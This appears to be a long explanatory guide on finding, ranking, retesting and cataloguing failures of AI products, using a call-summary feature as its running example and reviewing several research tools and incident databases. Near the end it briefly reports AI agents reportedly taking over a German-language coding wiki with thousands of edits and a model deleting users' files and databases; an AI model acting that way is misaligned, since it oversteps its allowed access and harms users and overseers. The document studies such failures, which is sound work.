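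For rare failures, 20 calls are far too few. If a failure happens with probability $p$ on each call, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ calls is $1-(1-p)^n$. To make that chance at least 95%, the team needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| True failure rate | Calls needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 35% | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The earlier spreadsheet, which recorded ten refusals turned into orders in 2,000 calls, is an example of the last row. That failure is narrower and worse than a missing decision. The team can find common failures in an afternoon of reading, but to find rare and serious ones it needs either hundreds of calls or transcripts that a tester has written to provoke them.

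### What complaints miss

A team can't rely on complaints after shipping a feature to find its failures, because people often don't notice a failure, or notice it and say nothing.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Three models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, marked signals in each conversation, such as "user corrects AI" or "factual error". Claude Opus 4.6 then used those signals to classify the conversation. About 63% of the conversations contained some failure. The user visibly reacted in 12% of those, for instance by complaining or repeating the request, and gave no sign that anything was wrong in 79%. The remaining 9% were mixed. The most common patterns included answering a question the user hadn't asked and giving a wrong answer with complete confidence.

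The 79% figure is probably too high for most products. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they had no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with several messages, 50% of failures were invisible, which is a better figure to remember. The full set also has no human labels to check against. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels in a sample of 10,000, but both could be wrong. A user who leaves after a mediocre answer might have got what they needed.

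Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop is good news, but the invisibility means less because no user saw the new answers or could have objected to them.

Even the 50% may be too optimistic for call summaries. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users tend to be experts and can run the code. The next support agent, by contrast, wasn't on the call, and a summary that omits the refusal still reads well. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, the guidebook chapter that goes with the worksheet, uses the term "background error" for a mistake that neither the user nor the system detects. Google PAIR recommends a dedicated testing process for these errors, since feedback is unlikely to reveal them.

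Complaints also give a distorted picture of which failures matter. Customers who get an unwanted phone or never receive their order will call. But if a customer declines a more expensive contract and the summary omits her refusal, the only effect may be that another agent offers the contract again next week and slightly annoys her. Complaints are still worth reading because each one involves a real consequence. They can show that a failure exists, but a failure that draws few complaints may still be common.

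### Consequence and rank

To state the consequence, the team works out how the failure would affect a person. A missing decision does no harm until someone opens the case. Suppose agents act on the wrong assumption in 2% of the affected calls. That would mean about 70 to 230 wrong orders a month, and for each one the company would have to collect a phone, refund a charge and answer an angry call. The 2% is also invented, and in a real case it would be the least reliable number in the estimate. The team could improve it by giving a few agents bad summaries and watching what they do.

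A team with 30 cases has to decide which to deal with first, usually by severity, frequency and how easy the failure is to detect. In failure mode and effects analysis, a group typically scores each of these from 1 to 10, with a higher detection score for failures that are harder to notice, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". The multiplication is unsound, although it is quick and looks objective. The scores are ordinal, which means they only show order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

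Shebl and colleagues give an example that fits the call summaries well. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for frequency and 8 for detection has a product of 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. The first could be a misspelt name, and the second could be a summary that wrongly records a caller's identity as confirmed. Few people would call these equally urgent. If the team raises each severity score by one point, the misspelt name rises to 256 but the identity error only to 216.

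Scores can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak loses an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, but gets a medium rating because each spill is negligible. The other loses ten pounds once a week and gets a high rating. Similarly, a team could give a low rank to a summary error that wastes one minute of each customer's time, although it affects 10,000 customers.

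Krisper also objects to including detection, because a hazard isn't less severe just because somebody can detect it. That's right about severity, but detection still matters if someone will, in practice, catch the failure in time to prevent the harm. An agent could find every missing refusal by playing the recording, but won't do so with a customer waiting. Google PAIR lists multitasking and time pressure among the conditions that make errors riskier, and both are normal in a call centre.

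People who know about these flaws still use the method. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on safety checks in a form of radiotherapy, relies on such scores, though an appendix explains that they are "not reliably suited for prioritization". The discussion that leads to the scores may be useful even if the product of the three numbers isn't.

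For product failures, a simple alternative is to first separate out every case that could seriously harm someone's health, safety, finances or legal position, and review those one by one, however rare they are. The team then ranks the others by real quantities, such as wrong orders a month or hours of support time, with a range for each. It measures detection as the share of failures that agents caught in a test. Some of these numbers will be guesses, but an estimate such as "2% of agents' decisions" is easier for a colleague to challenge than a score of 7.

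### Response, owner and retest date

The two main types of solution in Google PAIR's worksheet are collecting feedback from users and giving them control. Control is more useful here because agents can't report what they don't notice. The team could show the last few lines of the transcript under the summary, but it should first check when the customer decided in each of the seven failed calls. If three of the seven refusals came several minutes before the end, the last lines would not include them. The completed case therefore has a second measure, in which agents confirm a paid order with the customer before placing it. The team may also add "always state what the customer decided" to the prompt, which takes almost no effort to try.

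The limit that the team set before the first test also helps at the retest, when people who have just spent a month on a fix are likely to judge it generously. Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and found that their judgements of whether a model was ready for use were subjective and followed no common standard. The owner, who should be one named person, applies the limit. The retest needs a date as well as a list of triggers, because some changes are never announced, such as a new script for agents that alters how calls end. Deciding who keeps the cases and removes old ones is a separate problem for the company as a whole.

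Suppose the supplier updates the model in January. The team runs 20 calls again and finds two failures, down from seven. This is not strong enough evidence to close the case. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of results, gives a p-value of about 0.13, meaning that if the update had changed nothing, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 13% of the time.

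Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and recommend a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability that one version is better than the other. If the team starts with no opinion about either failure rate, the probability that the new model fails less often is about 97%. It is reasonable to believe that the update helped, but not yet that it fixed the problem. The Wilson interval for two failures out of 20 is about 3% to 30%, so the new model could still lose the decision in up to 6,000 calls a month.

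With 100 calls before and 100 after, a drop from 35 failures to 10 would be clear, since chance would produce such a difference less than once in 10,000 times. The new failure rate would be between about 6% and 17%, or 1,100 to 3,500 failed calls a month. This would be a large improvement, but the agents would still need the confirmation step.

A small retest is more informative if the team uses the same transcripts for both versions. Bowyer and colleagues explain that differences in difficulty between the questions then largely cancel out. If the new model fixes five of the seven failures and breaks nothing that worked before, an exact test on the pairs gives a p-value of about 0.06. If it fixes all seven but fails on two other calls, the net improvement is still five, but the p-value is about 0.18. Those two calls would also be worth examining, since the update may have introduced a new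 problem.

Old transcripts become less useful for estimating the failure rate once a team has used them to improve the product. A developer who adjusts the prompt until all 20 transcripts pass has shown only that it works on those 20. It is best to keep them as a regression test, which the team repeats after each change, and to sample new calls to estimate the rate.

An AI judge also needs a fresh check when the model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of human labels to correct the judge's scores for several models, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. If the judge is weak, the correction can greatly magnify the resulting error. For example, if the new model wrote smoother summaries, the judge might overlook more omissions in them. The measured rate would then fall even though agents were no better off. Labelling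 some of the new model's summaries by hand would reveal this.

Before closing the case, the team has to state what failure rate it would accept. If it accepts 2%, it needs to test at least 149 new calls without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Even then, as many as 400 summaries a month could lack the customer's decision.

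## Tools and exercises for finding and writing failure cases

A team that lists possible errors can miss important ones, as the two hospital teams did with doses that patients never received. Researchers have built tools and exercises that should help. Some are for imagining what could go wrong with a product that doesn't exist yet, and others are for running a model and recording its mistakes. The call-summary team could use both kinds, but it can't fill in the example or the rate in a failure case until somebody has seen a bad summary.

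### Guessing before there is a product

Microsoft's AI Playbook is for teams planning a language-based product. Hong, Fourney and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at a large technology company before building it (*Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook*, 2021). The practitioners' teams often built no prototype, or tested only ideal situations, because they were short of tools and time.

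With the Playbook, a team answers questions about its planned product and gets a list of failures that such a product is likely to have. For the call summaries, the list might include words that the speech recogniser transcribes incorrectly. The Playbook takes little effort to use and doesn't require a model, so a team can start on its first day. But two teams that give the same answers will get the same list, even if one has a good summariser and the other has a bad one.

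Hong and colleagues conclude that the Playbook could get teams to plan for failures as well as ideal situations, and standardise how they describe failures from a user's point of view. They also think it could give designers, data scientists and engineers something to discuss together. These planning benefits aren't evidence that the predicted failures occurred, or that teams with a list shipped better products.

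The Seamful XAI exercise also covers where a failure would come from and whether users should know about it. XAI stands for explainable AI, a field that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a result. A "seam" is a mismatch between what developers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank's software that rejects a good customer with four active loans because it still applies an old limit of three, although the rules now allow five. A loan officer who knew about this mismatch could ask for a manual review.

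The exercise has three steps:

1. Participants choose a breakdown, such as loan officers who rely too much on the software.
2. They imagine that they want to cause this breakdown and ask what they could do to make it happen. They go through six stages, from collecting the data to updating the product, and write down each mismatch as an expectation and a reality.
3. They decide which mismatches to show users. A mismatch qualifies if it helps users act on the AI's advice, justify rejecting it, or adapt it to their own purposes.

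An agent might order a phone that the customer refused. Someone on the call-summary team who wanted to cause this breakdown could train the summariser on news articles. The expectation would be that important points come in full sentences, while in reality customers refuse things in two or three words. Agents should be shown this mismatch because they can check the transcript before placing an order. A mismatch between British and American spelling could stay hidden.

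In the study, 43 people tried the exercise on the imaginary lending software. They included designers, product managers, data scientists, specialists in AI ethics and five loan officers. A team can do the exercise together, but here each person worked with a facilitator for an average of 65 minutes. Only one participant knew about seamful design beforehand, yet everyone wrote at least one seam. They wrote 85 in total and chose to reveal 47, of which 35 concerned what happens after launch. The researchers saw no obvious differences between job roles, which suggests that people without technical training can do the exercise too.

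These results are less impressive than they sound, because participants were given four breakdowns and several example seams that the researchers had developed with loan officers. The study did not compare the exercise with a simpler one, and no loan officer made decisions with the finished information on the screen. Ehsan and colleagues call the findings formative rather than evaluative.

Participants found it hard at first to describe a seam in a way others could use. Some also expected disputes over what to reveal, since a product team with a launch plan may want to hide a weakness that an ethics team wants to show. One user researcher wanted to know what share of the AI's decisions each seam affected, but the exercise can't measure that because it doesn't involve running the software.

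### Passing a developer's knowledge to a designer

A designer needs to know what the summariser learned from to spot the mismatch with news articles. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool of the same name for passing on this kind of knowledge while a team is still planning its product. An AI developer first draws the plan as a chain of blocks, one for each stage from defining the problem to collecting feedback. Each block comes with a prompt, for example to describe where the training data come from and how the team will prepare them.

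A designer or product manager then looks for harms with a second set of questions about the same blocks, such as whether the product suits the conditions in which people will use it. They can also invent people the product might affect, and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, simulates how each would react to the plan. If the developer has written "news articles" in the data block, a designer who knows what support calls are like has a good chance of noticing the problem.

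The study had 18 practitioners in six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer who didn't know one another. The developers wrote plans for products that the researchers had adapted from real AI incidents, and the other 12 participants looked for harms. Each of the 12 used all three of these tools, on a different plan each time:

| Tool | Harms found, on average | Median likelihood, from 1 to 4 |
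|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with a standard table for harms | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO without imaginary people | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with imaginary people | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool each had come from. They considered the harms from both versions of AI LEGO more likely than those from Google Docs, but not more severe.

Some of the extra harms may be GPT-4's ideas, reworded by participants. This isn't necessarily a problem, but one designer worried that they couldn't tell which of the simulated concerns were true or important without more research. The teammates also worked in separate sessions, so the study tested whether a designer can use a developer's plan, not how well the two would work together.

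Because the products came from real incidents, the researchers could have checked how often participants predicted what had gone wrong. Instead, they rated how likely the harms were themselves, so the 5.6 is a count of plausible harms. A list of six plausible harms would be a good start for the call-summary team, but the team would still need to test each one.

### Drafting risks from other models' documents

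People who build AI products have already documented many failures, and participants in the seamful design study suggested using these records. One called limitation documents an "inexpensive yet rich source" of seams, and another proposed turning their unused information into "activated knowledge". RiskRAG makes similar use of public documents, but to draft the risk section of a model card.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used the same 2,672 cards with original risk sections as the AI Model Risk Catalog, plus 649 cases from the AI Incident Database. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.

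For the retrieval step, the user supplies a description of the new model. Software converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and does the same for the stored model descriptions and incidents. It then calculates how similar the new vector $a$ is to each stored vector $b$:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

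RiskRAG takes the risk sections of the ten models most similar to a new one, along with the ten most similar incidents. For a new summariser, the most similar models would probably be other summarisers. The similarity score is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, and lower the more they diverge.

In the generation step, GPT-4o rewrites the risks as short phrases that start with a verb. It drops risks that don't apply to the new model and adapts others. For example, a warning about languages other than English can become one about languages other than Chinese if the new model was trained on Chinese text. A second tool suggests four likely uses for the model. RiskRAG then links the risks to these uses and to countermeasures from the retrieved cards. A risk ranks higher if it affects more uses or has caused a recorded incident.

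To test the retrieval, the researchers took 215 popular models with existing risk sections and gave RiskRAG only the models' descriptions. In the table, recall is the share of the risks listed by developers that RiskRAG found, and precision is the share of the risks it returned that developers had listed.

| Similar cards used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 75% |
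| 15 | 15% | 78% |

With ten cards, RiskRAG found three quarters of the risks that developers had listed, but four out of five of its suggestions were not on the developers' cards. Many of these suggestions are probably right, since developers leave out many risks. The researchers read the results for ten of the most popular models and considered most of the suggestions relevant.

A much simpler retrieval method, which compares the words in two texts, did about as well, with 21% precision and 75% recall for ten cards. Rao and colleagues still preferred the vectors that represent meaning because they produced broader and more detailed lists. But a company that wants to find risks in its own limitation documents could reasonably start with an ordinary text search.

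In the first user study, 50 developers had to write an email asking a manager to approve a model for a hiring chatbot. They read both a RiskRAG report and the risk sections of an ordinary model card, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, against 3.40 for the ordinary card, and 4.08 against 3.08 for giving clear ways to reduce them. The scores for relevance to the task were 4.27 and 4.04, a difference that could be due to chance. This smaller gain matters to a product team because its main difficulty is working out what a general risk means for its own users.

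The second study had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for describing photos or writing subtitles, explained their choice, read an account of a past incident and a risk report, and chose again. Each person did this once with RiskRAG and once with ordinary cards. RiskRAG helped developers and designers name more risks and give better reasons for their choice, and developers also suggested more countermeasures. Media professionals' explanations improved too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

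Among developers, 58% preferred RiskRAG, as did 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice after reading the reports, which Rao and colleagues link to more careful thinking. That seems plausible, but the study can't show whether anybody made better choices, because the researchers deliberately picked models of similar quality.

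RiskRAG also makes mistakes. It listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that can only read images. A developer would spot this mistake at once, but a salesperson might not. A RiskRAG draft could give the call-summary team good ideas about what summarisers get wrong, but it would contain no summaries of the team's own calls, and the team's model may not share the documented weaknesses of ten similar models.

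### Watching a model fail

People who design AI products often plan for failures without trying the model. For *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) interviewed ten user researchers, designers and product managers with an average of about five years' experience with AI products. One read science fiction for ideas about possible failures, and another pretended to be the model while people tried out a prototype. Several released a first version fairly quickly and relied on users' feedback and error logs.

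The researchers then had the same ten people try a real model for an imaginary app, which would teach vocabulary by naming the objects in a user's photos. The model labelled a croissant a cat, because croissants weren't among the objects it had learned to recognise, and it labelled planets as balls. A product manager who had heard that such models do worse on people of colour tested this and found a dark-skinned person whom the model missed. He then tried a photo of someone with many facial tattoos, and the model missed that person too. Brainstorming might have produced the test for skin colour, but it probably wouldn't have produced the one for tattoos.

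The tool that came out of this work, fAIlureNotes, leads designers through such tests. A designer describes a group of users, such as tourists in Berlin, and a situation, such as a guided walk. The designer then uploads or generates a photo and marks the objects that the app should name. Only after that does the model run. Software pairs the designer's boxes with the model's, choosing the pairs with the lowest total cost:

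$$\text{cost} = 0.5 \times \text{label mismatch} + 0.5 \times \text{box mismatch}$$

The label mismatch is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ, and the box mismatch depends on the distance and overlap between the two boxes. A pair with different labels is a false detection. An object that only the designer marked is a missed detection, and one that only the model marked is an unnecessary detection. If the designer writes "taxi" and the model returns "car", the tool records a false detection and reports that "taxi" isn't one of the model's labels. If the model marks a car in the background that the designer didn't mark, the tool records an unnecessary detection.

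The designer rates how serious each failure is, groups similar failures and writes down how the app should respond. For instance, if the model fails on rotated photos, the app could ask users to hold the camera straight and try again. The tool also counts failures for each user group, so the designer can see whether the app would serve tourists better than exchange students.

Writing down the expected result before looking at the model's output may be the best exercise, and it requires no special software. Someone who reads a fluent summary first may not notice that it omits the fact that the customer refused something. A member of the call-summary team could listen to a call, write down what the customer decided, and only then open the summary.

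For the evaluation, eight designers and two product managers used both fAIlureNotes and Hugging Face's interactive model card, which lets people upload a photo and see the result. All ten wrote down ideas for handling failures when they used fAIlureNotes, but none did with the model card, although five talked about patterns they had noticed. Testing took about six minutes per image with fAIlureNotes and about five with the model card.

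The two tools weren't equally suited to the task, because fAIlureNotes has a space for notes and the researchers gave participants a detailed tour of it, whereas the model card has nowhere to save results. A blank document next to the model card might have narrowed the gap between the tools. Unnecessary detections also made up 56% of the recorded errors, probably because participants marked only the objects that interested them. One designer wanted a way to tell the software that something wasn't an error.

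Testing an image takes six minutes, so a designer can test only about ten an hour and will probably miss rare failures. The designer who wanted to correct the software also expected that grouping failures on a canvas would become awkward with hundreds of them.

### Finding patterns in users' reports

After launch, users encounter far more outputs than a product team can test. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) describes Deblinder, a tool built to help developers learn from users' written descriptions of failures. In ordinary software, a single bug report may be enough to find the faulty code. With an AI model, one wrong answer may be a fluke, so developers need several similar reports and must then test whether there is a pattern.

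The researchers trained a model to recognise whether people in photos were wearing glasses, and it was right more than 99% of the time. They then paid online workers to explain why it had got some photos wrong, which produced 163 reports. For a second model, which captioned images, workers described how each caption was wrong, producing 55 reports. Asking how an output is wrong probably works better for call summaries, because an agent can see that the refusal is missing but can only guess why.

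Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and arranges them on a map, with similar phrases close together and frequent ones in larger type. A developer who sees "thin", "transparent" and "rims" near each other may suspect that the model overlooks glasses with thin or clear frames. To test this, the developer can use Deblinder to find more photos of people with such glasses and count the model's errors, or to darken the frames in a photo and see whether the model's answer changes.

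The tests are necessary because reports come only from failures, so the developer can't use them alone to work out what share of long calls fail. Suppose agents report 50 summaries that omit the customer's decision, and 30 of these calls lasted more than ten minutes. If 60% of all calls last that long, and agents are as likely to report a failure on a long call as on a short one, the summariser does no worse on long calls, even though most of the reported failures come from them.

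Cabrera and colleagues tested Deblinder with ten people who had at least three years' experience in machine learning, eight of them doctoral students. All ten found consistent patterns with supporting evidence. The researchers also retrained the model with extra photos of the kinds participants identified, and its performance improved. Deblinder is the only one of the six methods with direct evidence that its results improved a model, though that evidence comes from one fairly simple task.

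The workers saw only photos that the researchers already knew the model had got wrong, so the study doesn't show whether users would notice such mistakes in daily life. The researchers found that failure reports work best where users understand the input and can see the output directly. The agent who took a call is therefore the best person to report a bad summary of it, because they know what the customer decided and could check the summary as soon as the call ends.

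### Choosing a method

The six methods differ most in what people need before they start and whether anybody sees the model fail.

| Method | Starts from | Produces | Real or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Playbook | Answers about a planned language product | A list of likely failures | Guessed |
| Seamful XAI | Participants' knowledge of the product and its users | Mismatches, and a choice of which to show users | Guessed |
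| AI LEGO | A developer's plan | Possible harms at each stage | Guessed |
| RiskRAG | Model cards and incident records | A draft risk section | Documented for similar systems, guessed for this one |
| fAIlureNotes | User groups, situations and images | Examples of failures, with ideas for handling them | Real |
| Deblinder | Users' reports of failures | Patterns that developers have tested | Real |

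Only RiskRAG uses existing limitation and risk documents as its main source. A team could also bring such documents to the seamful design exercise, but the study didn't test this. The call-summary team's document contains only one relevant sentence, so the team would gain little from searching for more and should use that sentence to decide what to test.

The team has two weeks left and a product it can already run, so it shouldn't spend much of that time guessing. An hour on the second step of the seamful design exercise would probably be worthwhile, because imagining how to cause a wrong order is a good way to think of causes nobody has considered. The team could then listen to 20 calls, write down each customer's decision, and compare the notes with the summaries. After launch, it could collect reports from the agents who took the calls. A team that is still choosing a model would get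 more out of AI LEGO and RiskRAG, because it can still change the plan.

Guesses also help with failures that may not come up in 20 ordinary calls, such as when a caller falsely claims to have already confirmed their identity.

No study has compared the six methods on the same product. Most of the studies measured how many failures people listed, how well they explained a choice or which tool they preferred. These measures can favour a method that produces long lists, but a team with little time might be better off with three failures that really happen.

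### What has changed with newer models

Several of these studies used models that are now old, and their age affects some results more than others. When designers tried fAIlureNotes, two thirds of the objects they marked were not on the fixed list of objects the model could recognise. Current general-purpose models have no such list and would almost certainly recognise a croissant, for example. Repeating the study today would therefore reveal different and probably fewer failures.

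The procedure is still useful, but comparing expected and actual results is harder for text than for labelled boxes. Two summaries can use different words and both be right, so the team needs its written rule for what counts as a failure.

Several newer tools, including RiskRAG, AI LEGO, AHA! and Farsight, use language models to suggest failures. AHA! combines a language model with online workers to generate examples of harm, and Farsight suggests possible harms to people who are writing prompts for an AI product. Rao and colleagues compare AHA! and Farsight with their own tool, and neither of the two distinguishes between the risks of different models. As models improve, their suggestions will probably get better, and a chatbot can already produce 50 possible failures of a call summariser in a few seconds. Finding out which of the 50 happen takes much longer, so tools that help with testing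 may now be more useful.

Language models can also help sort reports. Potts and Sudhof used them to look for signs of failure in 100,000 conversations, so a company with thousands of reports may no longer need Deblinder's map of key phrases. It would still have to check whether the groups the model produces are real patterns.

Ehsan and Riedl, two of the researchers behind Seamful XAI, have since applied their ideas to large language models. In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), they argue that looking inside such a model is of little use to most people. A student who wants help with homework gains nothing from knowing what activates a particular artificial neuron. *PatchLens* (2026) instead adapts for non-experts a technique for studying a model's internal workings. It says seamful design for AI has so far dealt with mismatches in how people use a system, not with the inside of the model.

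Ehsan and Riedl suggest showing people what their colleagues did with the AI's earlier advice and why, which is more practical for support agents. In their example, a salesperson follows the AI's recommended price and loses a client, when most colleagues had rejected such recommendations. In an earlier study they cite, this kind of information helped people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare judge when to trust it. In the call-summary product, an agent who corrects a summary could leave a short note such as "Customer refused the phone". The next agent would see the correction before placing an order, and the product team would get a failure report with the input, the output and what was wrong.

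## Building a company-wide collection that people use

The call-summary team now has a failure case with an example, a measured rate and an owner. Suppose that six months later, another team starts building summaries of conversations in the phone company's shops, so that staff can see what a customer discussed on an earlier visit. Customers in shops also turn things down in two or three words. If the case is still in the call-summary team's bug tracker, the second team will probably have to discover the problem for itself.

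Setting up a failure collection takes a database, a form and somebody to look after them, but getting people to use it is much harder. NASA has kept a similar database of lessons since the early 1990s, and two audits ten years apart found that many of its managers made little use of it.

### How reports become cases

Reports of failures come from several parts of a company, and they have different gaps.

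| Source | What it usually provides | What somebody has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A failure rate and the test conditions | An example from a real product and its consequence |
| Red team | A striking example | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Support ticket | A real customer and a real consequence | The model's input and output |
| Incident | A consequence, often with a timeline | Which other products could fail in the same way |

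The collection needs a curator who notices when two reports may describe the same failure and asks for any missing information. For example, a tester may report that summaries leave out short answers, while a support worker reports that a customer received a phone she didn't want.

A company can also look for failures that nobody has reported. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a method in which AI models read past conversations for signs that the model didn't help, including signs that users give without realising it. The aim is to find problems in unexpected situations that the company doesn't yet test for. The method would need some adapting for call summaries, because the agent who reads a summary doesn't talk to the model. The nearest equivalent signs might be the agent editing the summary or opening the recording straight after reading it.

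OpenAI has also introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Both examples are about getting failures into a company's records, but the evidence on whether a designer in another department can find them comes mainly from spaceflight.

The report form should be short enough for an agent to complete between two calls. The agent could send the summary with one sentence on what is wrong, and software could attach the transcript and the model and prompt versions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar division, recommending what an incident report should include and, separately, what developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

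The company also has to decide what counts as a failure. If the form requires a description of harm, an agent who spots the missing refusal in time will have nothing to enter. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out a similar gap in the European Union's reporting categories, which don't cover AI misbehaviour that involves no security incident and no measurable harm. An internal collection should probably accept such cases, since the next agent may be less attentive.

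### Merging duplicates

If 40 agents report the same missing refusal, the collection should have one case with 40 reports attached. The AI Incident Database, the public collection of press reports that Rao and colleagues compared with model cards, groups all reports about an incident under one number. Incident 3, which covers the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft, had 18 reports when *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the database.

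McGregor kept all the reports partly because they can disagree about what went wrong, and partly because their number gives a rough idea of public interest. Several reports also contain more of the words people might search for than one report does, which is probably the greatest benefit for a company. For example, an agent might write "she said no to the phone", the customer "I never ordered this", and an engineer "omitted turn". If all three reports stay attached to the case, searching for any of these phrases will find it.

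The curator can merge two reports when the same kind of wrong output leads to the same consequence, even if nobody knows the cause yet. Some of these merges will turn out to be mistakes. A speech recogniser that drops the word "not" and a summariser that leaves out a refusal can both lead to an order the customer didn't want, but they need different fixes. Because the original reports remain, an engineer can split the merged case later.

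A company can also lose information by treating a new event as a repeat. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had not published the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The behaviour may well have been similar, but a new event shows that a problem is still happening, how large it is and whom it affects. The curator should therefore add the new report's date, product and consequence to the existing case, rather than simply close the report as a duplicate.

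### Labels for the product and for the cause

The AI Incident Database offers full-text search with facets, which are categories that a user can tick to narrow the results. The first version had facets for publication, author, submitter and incident number, and updated the results with every keystroke.

McGregor designed the AI Incident Database for product managers, risk officers and engineers in companies, as well as for researchers. In one of his examples, a risk officer at a social network searches for "translate" before the launch of automatic translation. The search returns 40 reports, including one about a man whom police arrested after his "good morning" post was mistranslated as "attack them". The risk officer learns that the company can't rule out such mistakes but can clearly mark the text as a machine translation. In another example, an engineer working on self-driving cars finds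 the case of a woman in China whom a camera system shamed for jaywalking after it mistook her picture on the side of a bus for a pedestrian. The engineer can then include pictures of people in the safety tests.

Both searches start from the product. User-facing teams usually have to search this way, because they know what they are building long before they know which component will fail. An engineer repairing the speech recogniser has the opposite need and wants every case in which it dropped a word, whatever the product. A case therefore needs labels for both the product situation and the technical cause. The missing refusal could have these:

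| Product situation | Technical cause |
|---|---|
| Input: a spoken conversation | Error: omission |
| Task: summary | Component: not yet known |
| Reader: a colleague who wasn't there | Trigger: a very short answer |
| Decision: placing a paid order | Versions of the model, prompt and speech recogniser |

With these labels, the shop team could find the case even though it isn't building anything for telephones. The label for the decision may be the most useful, because it links products that have little else in common. For example, a chatbot that books repairs can also charge a customer for something she declined.

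Agreeing on one set of labels for a whole company could take months. McGregor planned to let different groups create their own sets of labels, which would all filter the same incidents. For example, a non-profit could label incidents by type of discrimination, and a consultancy could label them by industry. In the phone company, support staff could maintain the situation labels and engineers the technical ones.

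A few fields should still be compulsory. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with another public collection and found only six compatible fields. The AI Incident Database had no field for the sector where an incident happened. Neither collection had enough detail on causes, and severity was difficult to judge from either.

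Labels can also be too abstract. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents in the news. One entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), has the labels "Safety" and "Privacy". These may help a policy analyst, but a team building a tool to tidy up folders would do better to search for "delete". According to the entry's AI-generated summary, OpenAI had warned of possible risks beforehand, but users still lost their files.

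### What the AI Incident Database can teach a product team

The main criticism of the AI Incident Database is that its press reports rarely give developers enough technical detail to avoid the same mistake. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept this criticism in *From Incidents to Insights*. They analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and argue that it is more useful for studying who takes responsibility after a failure.

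The database's editors had tried to get more detail by collecting official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents since that effort began had a response. Another plan was for safety experts to label incidents with possible technical causes, but no incident had such a label yet.

Richards and colleagues also describe an exception. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, another researcher could identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, because transport investigators had published detailed reports. The quality of the entry depended on their investigation, and most AI incidents have no public investigator.

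A company can document its own cases in much more detail than a newspaper can. A newspaper might report that an AI system ordered a phone nobody wanted, but the phone company has the recording, the transcript and the summary, and can ask the engineers who built the feature. The criticism would apply to an internal collection only if the company failed to attach this information to its cases.

Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the database, although anyone can contribute. An internal collection could easily come to depend on a few enthusiasts too, and stop growing when they change jobs.

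There is some evidence that reading about incidents changes how people think about AI. In Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari's *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023), students on a university course about AI and society were given questionnaires before and after an 80-minute class with the database. Thirty-six students completed at least one questionnaire, and 30 completed both. In the class, each student looked through ten incidents and examined one closely, and then teams of four searched for an incident missing from the database.

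Two thirds of the students said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course, and nobody said it had made them less motivated. Some were surprised by how many incidents there were and how serious they could be. After the exercise, more students than before chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Feffer and colleagues suspect that this shift reflects the contents of the database, which include many accidents with self-driving cars. If so, a company's collection could also distort its staff's view of the risks. For example, a designer who reads 30 cases about missing words and none about privacy may conclude that privacy is under control.

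The study had no control group, and two of the three researchers taught the course, so some students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. It also relied on what students said about themselves and didn't test whether they could foresee more failures in a new product. Most still believed that engineers have a crucial part in preventing harm, but the database didn't give them a better idea of how to do it. This fits the earlier experiment, in which documentation helped practitioners notice ethical problems but not plan a response. A failure case that includes a response might help more than a news story, but this study didn't test that.

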